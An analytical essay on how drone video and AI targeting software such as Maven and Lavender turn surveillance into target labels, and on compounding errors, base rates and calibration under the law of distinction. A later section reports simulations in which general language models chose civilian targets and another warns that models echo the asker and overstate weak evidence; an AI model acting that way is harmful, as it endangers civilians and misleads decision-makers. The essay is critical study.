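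The next table applies the Red Cross's reading to clear daylight video. "Visible" means the video shows the fact itself, "inferable" means analysts can reasonably conclude it from the scene and its setting, and "not visible" means they need another source. If video does not establish that participation has begun, it cannot show that participation has ended.

| What the video shows | Likely harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | End of participation | What could fill the gap |
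|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man fires on troops; filmed throughout | Visible | Visible | Inferable | Visible while coverage lasts | The troops' own report |
| A man lays a bomb in a military road; filmed throughout | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Visible while coverage lasts | Inspection of the site; records of who uses the road |
| A man digs beside a road | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Inspection by engineers; earlier images of the site |
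| A man carries a long object | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | A closer or lower camera; troops nearby |
| A crowd gathers | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | A witness who can see the people; local officials |
| A truck with visible ammunition drives off | Inferable | Not visible before arrival | Inferable | Visible while coverage lasts | Intercepted calls; a source at the destination |
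| Men leave a firing site; launch not filmed | Inferable for the launch | Not visible for each man | Inferable for the launch | Not visible | Another aircraft's earlier video; launch radar for place and time |
| A woman watches troops and uses a phone | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | The content of the call |

A continuous combat function is even harder to see on video. Footage can add to the evidence if the same man appears in several attacks, but analysts usually need a face, a phone or an informant to confirm his identity. Under the US Manual, the question for a person engaged in a pattern of participation is whether he has permanently stopped, and video cannot show that either. It can show that he has gone home and hidden his weapon, but he may do that after every attack.

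### Signature strikes

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says that most US drone attacks were signature strikes, aimed at unidentified people because of their behaviour or other visible traits. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, he quotes a Reuters report that, of 500 "militants" drones killed between 2008 and 2010, only 8 per cent were organisers or leaders whose identities the attackers could have known beforehand.

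Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, concluded that some such strikes clearly comply with distinction, while others either violate it as a matter of law or require evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before it attacks. According to the UCLA International Institute's (2013) account of a lecture he gave on the article, he asks whether each signature is legally sufficient to make someone a target, and whether there is enough evidence that a particular person fits it.

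Heller considered two signatures adequate, with limits. One is transporting weapons, though merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons. The other is a known al-Qaeda compound, but if mainly civilians use it, it can be attacked only while it serves a military purpose.

He rejected three others entirely:

- being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity;
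- "consorting" with known militants;
- travelling by truck in a group of armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controls.

The lecture account presents these three as failures of evidence. They also seem to fail Heller's first question, because even perfect video of a man's age, companions and truck would not establish that he had committed a hostile act or had a lasting fighting role.

Heller found that the remaining signature, "facilitating" terrorism, is adequate if it means guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or providing ammunition during hostilities, but not if it also includes recruiting, spreading propaganda, giving money, or supplying food and lodging.

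On the Red Cross's reading, even the signature for transporting weapons requires the attacker to know more than Heller's summary suggests. The attacker would have to know that the truck is supplying the fighting and not a distant depot, or that the driver has a fighting role. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, military officials briefing lawmakers on a more recent US campaign acknowledged that they did not know the vehicles' exact destination or the names of the dead. The officials had still labelled the dead as enemies killed in action, because their conduct fitted intelligence about "terrorist" activity.

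Heller says analysts have to follow someone over time and use intercepted communications and human sources to confirm that he belongs to an armed group. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-ranking militants, and agencies were unlikely to spend that much effort on them. The most disputed strikes also took place in regions where such sources were scarce, including Pakistan's tribal areas, so analysts often had little to corroborate the video.

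Outsiders cannot check how the signatures worked in practice, because the US government has published neither the list nor the evidence behind particular strikes. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects officials' descriptions, which vary widely. One concerned people seen assembling a car bomb, which comes close to preparation for a specific attack, while a former ambassador gave the definition simply as a male between 20 and 40. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a leaked 2013 Pentagon study that contains only hints that US forces used signature strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Some strikes may also have relied on classified intelligence, but these sources do not show how many.

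### How viewers complete the picture

Krebs describes three kinds of limits on aerial images. Technical limits leave out details, cognitive limits affect how viewers fill the gaps, and social limits arise from the way people work with the technology.

Among the cognitive limits, she stresses three biases. People overestimate the likelihood of events they easily recall (availability bias), so soldiers who have recently faced rockets are more likely to mistake firewood for them. People also stay too close to their first estimate (anchoring) and interpret new information to fit what they already believe (confirmation bias). Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, analysts watched a man's car for about eight hours and took his errands as support for a tip about a white Toyota. The best argument for drones is that they can watch someone for a long time, but this does not correct a mistaken first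 label if analysts interpret every later scene to fit it.

One social limit on drone surveillance is how much attention and trust viewers give to images. In a simulation of decision-making under pressure, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods gave participants continuous access to images, along with spoken messages and text. Nearly all the participants missed important changes that were reported in the other sources but not visible in the images, and they did little cross-checking. In a patrol-mission experiment, Oron-Gilad and Parmet found that participants with a video feed from an unmanned ground vehicle took longer to orient themselves and respond to threats than those without it. Neither experiment tested whether people can tell civilians from fighters, but both suggest that adding video does not always improve decisions.

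Krebs also warns that people who depend on a sensor become worse at judging a situation without it. She does not want armed forces to give up aerial video, which she says provides a large amount of essential information. Her cases are strikes that went wrong, and correct readings rarely lead to a public investigation, so the cases show how misreadings arise but not how often.

She proposes, among other things, making disagreements about the meaning of a picture more visible to the people who decide. In the Gaza harbour attack, the drone operators raised a doubt after the first missile. They asked by radio where the compound ended, because they were worried about civilians on the public beach. They apparently received no answer before the second missile killed three of the four children.

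### The Kunduz video in court

Judges have had to decide what a commander could reasonably have seen in military video. The best-documented case concerns an air strike near Kunduz on 4 September 2009, six years before the attack on the hospital there.

Taliban fighters had seized two fuel trucks, which became stuck on a sandbank. The fighters invited villagers to take fuel so that the trucks would be lighter. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander in Kunduz, feared that the Taliban would use the trucks as bombs against his base. A US B-1 bomber found them around midnight, and several officers estimated from its video that about 70 people were present. The bomber had to leave to refuel. To get another aircraft, Klein reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although he had no troops at the site.

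*Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan* (Wilke, 2017) describes what happened next. Two US F-15E fighters arrived, and their infrared video appeared on both the pilots' and the Germans' screens. The pilots counted 50 to 70 people, close to the earlier German estimate, but disagreed with the Germans about who they were. The German air controller called them insurgents, while the pilots kept asking about the abducted drivers and questioned whether there was an imminent threat. At one point one pilot told the other, "dude, we can't bomb that", but at 1:49 a.m. they dropped two 500-pound bombs.

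Wilke attributes the different readings to what each side expected. The pilots were working under a new directive to limit air strikes, while the Germans had recently lost soldiers and felt under siege. Other differences may have mattered too, but the disagreement supports her main point that the same images can lead trained viewers to different conclusions about who is a civilian.

Klein also had an Afghan informant, who spoke by phone to an interpreter. The interpreter had no security clearance and had to stay outside the command post, so officers went back and forth between the interpreter and the post. Klein thought the informant and the video pointed to the same conclusion. Wilke found no evidence that the informant could see the trucks or the crowd himself. The video could support what he said about the trucks and the number of people, but it could not test his claim that they were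 all insurgents, which was the fact in doubt.

The base first reported 56 dead, all Taliban, a figure it calculated by assuming that the bombs had killed 80 per cent of 70 people. Later investigations put the total at between 50 and 179. The United Nations mission counted 109 dead, including 74 civilians, while the Afghan government counted 99, including 30 civilians.

Germany's federal prosecutor evaluated the video recordings, documents and interviews before closing a criminal investigation in 2010. Two relatives of civilian victims then sued the German state for compensation, according to a paper from the German parliament. At a hearing on 30 October 2013, the regional court in Bonn watched the video from the two jets (RFE/RL, 2013). The footage was meant to help determine whether Klein should have known that civilians had gathered around the trucks (Bleiker, 2013, *Kunduz trial continues*).

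In December the court rejected the claim because it found "no culpable official misconduct", according to DW's *Court rejects Kunduz claim* (2013). *High Altitude Legality*, the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of a later article by Wilke, reports that the court thought nobody could objectively have recognised civilians in the video, and that it allowed the commander to assume the people were combatants.

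Kolanoski attended the proceedings and analysed them in *Undoing the Legal Capacities of a Military Object* (2017). According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary, the paper examines how the court came to find that people visible only as infrared dots were Taliban. Kolanoski found that lawyers, judges and expert witnesses asked what a "military viewer" would make of the pictures, and that they avoided the words "combatant" and "civilian" during the hearing.

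Asking how a military viewer would have read the footage is a sensible way to judge whether an officer was at fault, because legal fault depends on what he could have known at the time. But if military viewers tend to read crowds as hostile, the court will judge them by a standard that includes that tendency.

The appeal court in Cologne also found no culpable breach of duty. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that German state liability law does not apply to the army's operations abroad. These rulings concerned compensation and fault, and they do not establish that infrared video can show who is a fighter. A viewer who cannot recognise civilians in a picture usually cannot recognise fighters in it either. Before an attack, the rule on doubt then requires the viewer to presume that the people are protected, unless another source gives good reason to think otherwise.

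## How AI turns surveillance data into a target label, and where it errs

Software that labels people in drone video works from the same kind of images that the officers watching the Kunduz sandbank had. It can search far more footage than they could, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. According to the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, the US military academy, algorithms can identify objects or patterns on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

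### From pixels to a score

Imagine a drone filming a road at dusk. A bomb-layer is digging at the roadside, and a shepherd is walking home.

The video first goes to a detector trained on thousands of labelled pictures. The detector searches each frame for similar shapes, draws a box around each one and adds a label such as "person", usually with a confidence score. It may miss a man in shadow or label a bush as a person.

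In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview, Katrina Manson describes Maven's early trials in Somalia. The algorithms examined each frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others, so the labels flickered. They also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Marking a person with a coloured blob could cover a weapon on their shoulder, while a box left it visible. After adjustments, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

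A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame by comparing position, speed and appearance. If the shepherd and the bomb-layer pass each other under a tree, the tracker may swap them, and the track that began at the hole then follows the shepherd home. The record that every later step relies on would then show one man who dug beside the road and went to the shepherd's house.

The risk of a swap grows the longer a drone watches someone, because the software has more opportunities to lose him. If a tracker handles 98 out of 100 such encounters correctly, the chance that it gets through ten of them without a swap is about 82 per cent.

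Software has to compare a series of frames to label an activity, because a single frame rarely shows whether a man is digging or leaning on a spade. Many programs use a list of activities that the developers fixed in advance. If the list includes "planting a bomb" but not "clearing a drain", a man clearing a drain may get the wrong label however sharp the video is. The label "planting a bomb" also implies a purpose that may not be visible, whereas "digging" describes only a movement.

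Fusion software combines the video with phone signals, radar and written reports, mostly by matching times and places. It can join records that belong to different people. A phone signal accurate only to a few hundred metres, for example, could come from any of several houses. The software may also count an informant's tip twice if it reaches the database through two agencies.

Finally, a program may score each person on contacts, movements and other records. The shepherd gets a high score because the file attributes the digging to him and he often phones a cousin who fights for the armed group. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that such systems can flag people for remote links to a fighter, such as having gone to the same school.

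### How errors combine

Suppose the detector is right 95 per cent of the time, the tracker 90 per cent and the activity label 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, all three steps are right in about 68 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). A supplier who advertises 95 per cent accuracy may be describing only the detector.

In practice, errors at different steps are correlated, because haze, distance or a steep camera angle affects every step at once. In the next table, half the video comes from clear days and half from hazy ones, and the average rates are the same as before.

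| | Detection | Tracking | Activity label | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Hazy days | 91% | 82% | 65% | 49% |
| Average | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The overall result rises only from 68 to 70 per cent, but on hazy days the chain is wrong slightly more often than it is right. A commander who knows only the average cannot tell how far to trust a given day's video.

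Errors with a shared cause do more damage when two sources seem to confirm each other. If a video label and an informant are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent. But if analysts pointed the drone at a man because of the informant's tip, and then interpreted his movements in light of it, both could be wrong in nearly 10 per cent. Colonel Klein's informant and video at Kunduz also appeared to agree, although neither established who was in the crowd.

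### What the published accuracy figures measure

The earliest public figures for Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that the system's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

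The two accounts may describe different trials, but both figures could come from the same one. Suppose 100 people and vehicles appear in a video, and the software correctly marks 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the real objects, but 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56 per cent, are wrong. An "accuracy" figure is of little use unless it is clear which share it measures.

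The best-known figures on Project Maven's accuracy come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. Military Times gives the Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, which show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints a passage in which a Central Command official says Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria.

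These numbers are more than two years old, and the Pentagon has had time to retrain or replace the models they describe, so they may not reflect Maven's accuracy today. Later accounts describe improvement but give no comparable rate. Kraus reports, for instance, that a US Army corps used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, but that figure doesn't measure how many were correct.

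Results on board drones have been weaker. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones she investigated. Developers had adapted Maven algorithms to look for Chinese warships, and in a summer 2025 demonstration they could sometimes recognise a destroyer, which is much larger and more distinctive than a man with a shovel.

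All these figures and demonstrations concern recognising objects. None gives a success rate for recognising activities, the step closest to the legal question of what a person is doing.

### Errors that begin in the training data

A detector works best on scenes that resemble the pictures its developers trained it on. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

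Developers can correct this kind of mismatch if they notice it. Manson told Bateman that US staff working on Ukraine gathered more satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight.

Targeting software may give no warning that its output is unreliable. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program reported 90 per cent confidence but was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, a mismatch known as poor calibration. According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the use of the wrong training data.

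People are harder to label correctly than tanks. An expert can recognise a tank by its shape, but nobody can confirm from a picture alone that a man has a lasting fighting role. That label has to come from other intelligence, which may be mistaken. US officials, for example, recorded unidentified dead as enemies because their conduct fitted an intelligence profile. Software trained on such records would repeat the assumption that people who fit the profile are enemies, and testers who checked it against the same records would count the resulting mistakes as correct.

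Confirmed examples of fighters are also scarce. They are often people an army has captured or who appear in an armed group's own publicity, and they may differ from members who stay hidden. With few examples, the software can give too much weight to a trait they share by chance. If 25 of 30 known fighters lived in one district, it may treat living there as a sign of membership.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that software may use ethnicity to tell targets from civilians if most of the targets in its training data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. Using that software where the civilians belong to the first group will endanger them. Viveros Álvarez adds that gender bias could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants, and that fighters' misuse of one ambulance could lead it to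 flag others. Developers sometimes fill gaps in the data with computer-generated images, which she warns are often inaccurate. Her article argues from possible failures and does not measure how often they occur.

Opponents also change their appearance on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A missed tank is a false negative, which is mainly a military problem. But when fighters dress and move like civilians, a model trained on those fighters may also flag civilians.

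### Wolf's stages of verification

Errors can enter before the software processes any data, when people decide what it should look for. Wolf, a legal researcher in Australia, therefore divides target verification into stages and argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage.

| Stage | What has to be decided | How a civilian could become a target |
|---|---|---|
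| Legal qualification | Which class of people may be attacked? | The class includes people whom the law protects |
| Choice of method | Will soldiers, analysts or software sort people into targets and non-targets? | The method makes more errors than an available alternative |
| Choice of features | By which traits will they do so? | Civilians share the traits |
| Classification | Does this person show the traits? | The data are wrong, the software malfunctions or the reviewer misses an error |
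| Identification and location | Is this the person on the list, and where is he? | The system finds someone else |

Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform can classify and locate him at the same moment. When software picks a name from a database, these become separate steps, so the army has to verify both that the named person is a lawful target and that the person it is about to attack is the one named.

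Wolf does not assume that software makes more errors than people. Where it does, choosing the slower human method could be a precaution, if the lives it is likely to save outweigh the military disadvantage.

His most useful distinction is between legally determinative features and proxy features. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. If a man may be attacked because he is transporting ammunition for an armed group, software that detects him doing so uses a determinative feature. A proxy feature is a trait that only tends to accompany that fact. A soldier's uniform is a proxy, since the law allows attacks on soldiers because they belong to the armed forces, whatever they wear. It is usually a very good proxy, at least in wars between states that enforce the wearing of uniforms.

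Members of armed groups seldom show such a reliable sign, so developers combine many weak ones. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten listed traits has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine traits, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70. A trait that points the other way can outweigh the rest, so the probability for a woman who shows nine traits might drop to 0.1 per cent.

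Someone then has to set the threshold for how many traits a person must show to be flagged. Wolf supposes that 99 per cent of people who show every trait are lawful targets, but that only half of all lawful targets show every trait. If the system flags only complete matches, one flagged person in 100 is not a lawful target, and the system misses half of the lawful targets. If the army lowers the threshold to 90 per cent of the traits, the system finds more lawful targets but also flags more civilians.

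Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a set of proxies leads to the wrong person, because the benefit of any further safeguard depends on that error rate. For every 200 people flagged, halving the error rate spares 20 people if the rate is 20%, but only one if it is 1%. At the lower rate, a delay with serious drawbacks is harder to justify.

A system can apply its proxies perfectly and still be wrong about whether a person is a fighter. Software may detect 99 per cent of phone changes in a test, but that does not show that changing phones is a sign of being a fighter. Reviewers need separate evidence of that link from the place and period in which the army will use the system.

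### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

Wolf illustrates his stages with two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, as +972 Magazine described them in April 2024. The facts are disputed, and he does not assume that the magazine's report is accurate.

According to the magazine's sources, Lavender analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had supplied it with data on known operatives, and the software searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. It proposed anyone above a set threshold as a target. A human operator checked only that the person was male, since the groups had no known female operatives.

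The Israeli military disputes this account. According to Wolf's paraphrase of Israel's reply to the press, critics should consider the wider targeting process, in which Israeli forces verify targets as they would without AI. The disagreement over how the ratings were used matters because a rating that prompts an analyst to open a file is much less dangerous than one that puts a man on a target list after a single check.

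If the magazine's account is right, civilians could have been at risk from the first stage onwards, because a class such as "Hamas operatives" may include people without the lasting fighting role that the Red Cross's reading requires. The proxies add another risk. Wolf cites media reports that they included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. None of these is a hostile act, though Wolf thinks the army probably combined them with other traits.

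War can also change what a proxy indicates. In peacetime, frequent changes of address might help distinguish fighters from civilians, but once bombing drives families from their homes, civilians move often too. Unless the developers update the model, it may treat displaced civilians' moves as evidence that they are taking part in hostilities.

Wolf interprets the rating as a probability. But a rating of 90 means a 90 per cent probability only if nine out of ten people with that rating are operatives, which the army would have to check against reliable evidence. Checking that a proposed target is male removes wrongly flagged women, but it cannot identify wrongly flagged men. If the groups really had no female operatives, every woman on the list was an error, and counting the women would give the army a minimum number of the system's mistakes.

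"Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked people already on the list and alerted operators when they reached home, and an attack followed. The magazine did not describe the system's sensors or data. If it relied on phones, a man who had lent his phone to his brother could set off an alert without being there. An attack on a home also endangers the rest of the household, which brings in the separate duty to take precautions to minimise civilian harm.

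### Locating a person by his face

Facial recognition is another way to find someone on a list. The software finds a face in a picture, extracts data about it, turns the data into a mathematical "faceprint" and compares this with a database (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025, *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*). The method works at a distance and without the person's knowledge, but specialists consider it less accurate than recognition by iris, fingerprint or gait.

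Error rates can be below 1 per cent when both pictures were taken for recognition, but can reach 20 per cent or more if either was taken in motion or without a clear background. A drone's picture of a man walking down a street is closer to the second case.

The error rate in face recognition also depends on the confidence threshold. In a 2018 experiment, the American Civil Liberties Union ran pictures of 533 members of the US Congress through Amazon's face-recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them, about 5 per cent, with police photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon objected that the organisation had set the threshold at 80 per cent, although Amazon recommended 95 per cent for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no published threshold for battlefield use.

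They also distinguish authentication, which checks whether someone is a particular man, from identification, which searches everyone in the database to find out who he is. Identification is generally harder, because every additional face in the database adds another chance of a false match. They expect armed forces to use identification against civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska found little sign that armed forces had used facial recognition widely for targeting, although the US Department of Defense had bought such software for small drones by early 2023. They argue that it would normally supplement other intelligence. That would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong person, but even a correct match establishes only who a person is, not what he has done or whether he still has a fighting role.

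### What language models add

Language models are usually used after other software has found a possible target. Manson told Bateman that the models used with Maven in the Iran war sped up the steps around targets rather than finding them by computer vision. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separates systems that collect and display information from those that also suggest what to do. Thunderforge, a US project awarded in March 2025, is of the second kind. It uses language models to draft operation plans and test them in simulated war games.

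Language models typically err by writing fluent statements that the evidence does not support. Manson also warns that models tend to agree with the person asking. If an officer asks a model to make the case for striking a man, it may write a persuasive one from weak evidence. An analyst's note that someone was "possibly digging" could become "placing a device" in the summary, and a lawyer who reads only the summary would not know that the analyst was unsure.

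Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can describe a scene without choosing from a fixed list of labels. They might therefore describe a man at the roadside as clearing a drain, even if nobody had thought to include that label. But they have no more pixels to work from than any other detector, and they might also describe him as preparing an ambush, in wording as confident as their description of his clothes.

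Drinkall tested three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted as states in conflict and chose their actions over several turns. All three chose civilian objects as targets, and their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

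The experiment used three public models that had not been adapted for military use and have since been superseded. Drinkall presents it as a proof of concept that cannot predict how adapted systems would behave. It did not test whether a model can recognise a fighter in a video. The most relevant result for targeting staff is the gap between Llama and Gemini, which suggests that changing the model can change which targets a system proposes, even if the instructions stay the same.

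### Whether software can measure the legal test

In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner (2024) argues that AI will make the law of targeting more objective. Software needs precise parameters, so armed forces will have to turn open-ended legal terms into criteria and numbers. He expects systems to infer direct participation in hostilities from observable behaviour, using scenarios that armed forces define in advance. He compares this with signature strikes.

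Vestner considers likely harm and direct causation objectively observable. He writes that only belligerent nexus is hard to identify, because it depends strongly on perceived intent. His view fits a man filmed firing on troops, but not the roadside digger, whose likely harm may be hidden, or an ammunition driver still on his way.

The Red Cross interprets belligerent nexus as rarely depending on private motives, so it is less of a special case than Vestner suggests. Software would still need information about the context of the act.

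A criterion can also be easy to measure and legally wrong, as with the signature based on military age and location that Heller rejected.

Vestner is more convincing when he says that programming forces states to clarify their position. An army that writes explicit rules for its software must decide whether buying bomb parts counts as participation, when the return from an attack ends, and whether a recruiter belongs to the target class. Lawyers can read those rules and object before anyone uses the system. This advantage largely disappears when software derives its own proxies from examples, as Lavender reportedly did, because there is no written rule for lawyers to review.

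He also proposes expressing doubt as a number. Armed forces might require 80 per cent certainty that a presumed civilian is not one, and in his view the figure could never be below 50 per cent. Any such threshold requires the program's scores to be calibrated, and the Air Force test of 2021 shows how far stated confidence can differ from actual accuracy. Even a well-calibrated score for an activity does not account for errors made earlier in the chain. If the tracker has swapped the shepherd and the bomb-layer, the program may correctly label the digging as bomb-planting, with a score of 95 per cent, while the drone is watching the shepherd's house.

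## How likely the label is to be right, and how sure the law requires an attacker to be

A 95 per cent score for bomb-planting is not the probability that the man at the shepherd's house is a lawful target. To estimate that probability, a reviewer needs to know how often the whole system flags people who are not targets and how many of the people it searched were real targets. The number of real targets does not depend on the software, and it can matter more than the software's quality.

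### From error rates to correct flags

Suppose a system searches the records of 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are lawful targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets and 5 per cent of everyone else. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so only about 15 per cent of the people flagged are lawful targets.

Anyone deciding whether to attack a flagged person needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who are civilians. Here it is 85 per cent. The false positive rate, which is the share of all non-targets in the population who are flagged, is 5 per cent. An officer who mistook that figure for the chance that a flagged person is a civilian would badly underestimate the risk.

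| Lawful targets among 100,000 adults | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its previous level raises the share of flags that are correct from 15 to 65 per cent. The whole gain disappears if the number of targets also falls to a tenth, which can happen without any change to the software, for example when most of the fighters leave the district.

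The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a target by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 90/5, or 18. Before the search, the odds for a given adult are 1 to 99. After a flag, they are 18 to 99, which is the same 15 per cent probability.

The same system's flags are right much more often in a smaller group with a higher proportion of targets. If 300 out of 1,000 people are lawful targets, it flags 270 of them and 35 others, so 89 per cent of its flags are right. This is a good reason to use software to check people whom other intelligence has already singled out, but only if the software relies on different signs from the ones that put those people in the group.

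Commanders seldom know the base rate, the share of the people under observation who are lawful targets. They can estimate it from an armed group's assumed size, but such estimates vary widely. A reviewer can repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

### What Lavender's "10 per cent" could mean

A press account reproduced in the AI Incident Database reports that Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated Gaza's residents, made what its users regarded as "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this a misidentification rate. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* concludes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the 10 per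 cent is a share of.

The 10 per cent figure for Lavender cannot be a false positive rate if +972 Magazine, which published the original report, is roughly right that the system marked up to 37,000 people. A false positive rate of 10 per cent would mean that Lavender wrongly flagged a tenth of all non-members, or about 230,000 people in a population of 2.33 million. Even if it had considered only adult men, roughly a quarter of the population, it would have wrongly flagged more than 50,000.

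The 10 per cent error rate makes sense as a false discovery rate, the share of people marked who were wrongly marked. The magazine's sources said that intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the people Lavender selected and found about 90 per cent of them correctly identified. That would mean up to 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked, which is consistent with the Lieber Institute's "thousands". If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The public record does not show how many of the wrongly marked people Israeli forces attacked.

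The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with an armed group, which can include people without a lasting fighting role. If a fifth of the 33,300 correctly identified members were clerks or fundraisers, another 6,660 people on the list would be civilians on the Red Cross's reading, and the false discovery rate would be 28 per cent.

The system's training method also makes its errors hard to count. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a tool that an Israeli intelligence officer presented in 2023, which the organisation believes was Lavender or a closely related tool. It used "positive unlabeled learning", which means that nobody had established the status of the people it searched. An unlabelled person who scores highly may be a hidden member of an armed group or a civilian who resembles one, and the training data cannot show which. To measure the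 false discovery rate, investigators must establish the status of a random sample of the people flagged, using evidence that the software did not use.

### The people just above the threshold

According to the reports that Human Rights Watch cites, Israeli officers set Lavender's threshold. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. The next table uses invented figures for the population of 100,000 with 1,000 targets.

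| Threshold | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of all flags that are right | Share right among the people added by lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 99 | 83% | – |
| Middle | 700 | 495 | 59% | 34% |
| Low | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 200 targets and 396 other people, so only a third of the additional flags are right. The average of 59 per cent doesn't show this because it includes the stronger cases from the top of the list.

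The law protects each person separately, so a commander cannot justify an attack on someone who barely passed the threshold by citing the accuracy of the whole list. The balance between civilians spared and fighters missed also differs between the last people added to a list and the list as a whole. Wolf writes that using features with an extremely high "rate of false positives", which corresponds to the false discovery rate used here, may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human operators do not correct the wrong flags.

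### When a score is a probability

To check whether a system's scores are calibrated, testers can group people by score and compare each group's scores with reliable evidence about who those people were.

A system calibrated for one district can give inaccurate scores in another. Suppose an 80 per cent score is accurate in a district where 1 per cent of adults are lawful targets. The army then moves the system to a district where only 0.1 per cent are, and the signs of membership are as common among fighters, and as common among civilians, as they were in the first district. The system will still give a person with the same signs a score of 80 per cent, but the probability that the person is a lawful target will be about 28 per cent.

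Forces also need to find out what happened after they acted on an estimate. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Israeli officers estimated the number of civilians in a building from how many people lived there before the war and the share of phones that had left the neighbourhood. If half the phones had gone, they presumed that a building that normally housed ten people now held five. The army rarely tried to count the civilians killed in a strike, so it could not tell how accurate the estimates were.

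### Several signs from one source

Target files often list several signs that point the same way, and a reader may feel surer with each one. Suppose a file records that a man changed his SIM card, that his phone went silent for a day, and that it then appeared in another town. Suppose also that each of these signs is ten times as common among fighters as among other people.

If the signs are independent, each multiplies the odds by ten. With a base rate of 1 per cent, three signs raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91 per cent.

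But one journey could explain all three signs. He may have travelled through an area without coverage and bought a local card when he arrived. The SIM card and the silence add almost no evidence once the analyst knows about the journey. If the three signs together count as no more evidence than one, the odds are 10 to 99 and the probability is about 9 per cent. The same file could support any figure between 9 and 91 per cent, depending on how far the signs overlap.

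Signs that come from the same source can also all be wrong for the same reason. If the man had lent the phone to his cousin, all three signs would be about the cousin. Similarly, several observations from one drone video would all be about someone else if the camera was following the wrong man.

Reviewers should therefore trace each sign back to the phone, video or informant it came from and count the sources. They should also ask whether an ordinary event could have produced all the signs.

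### SKYNET

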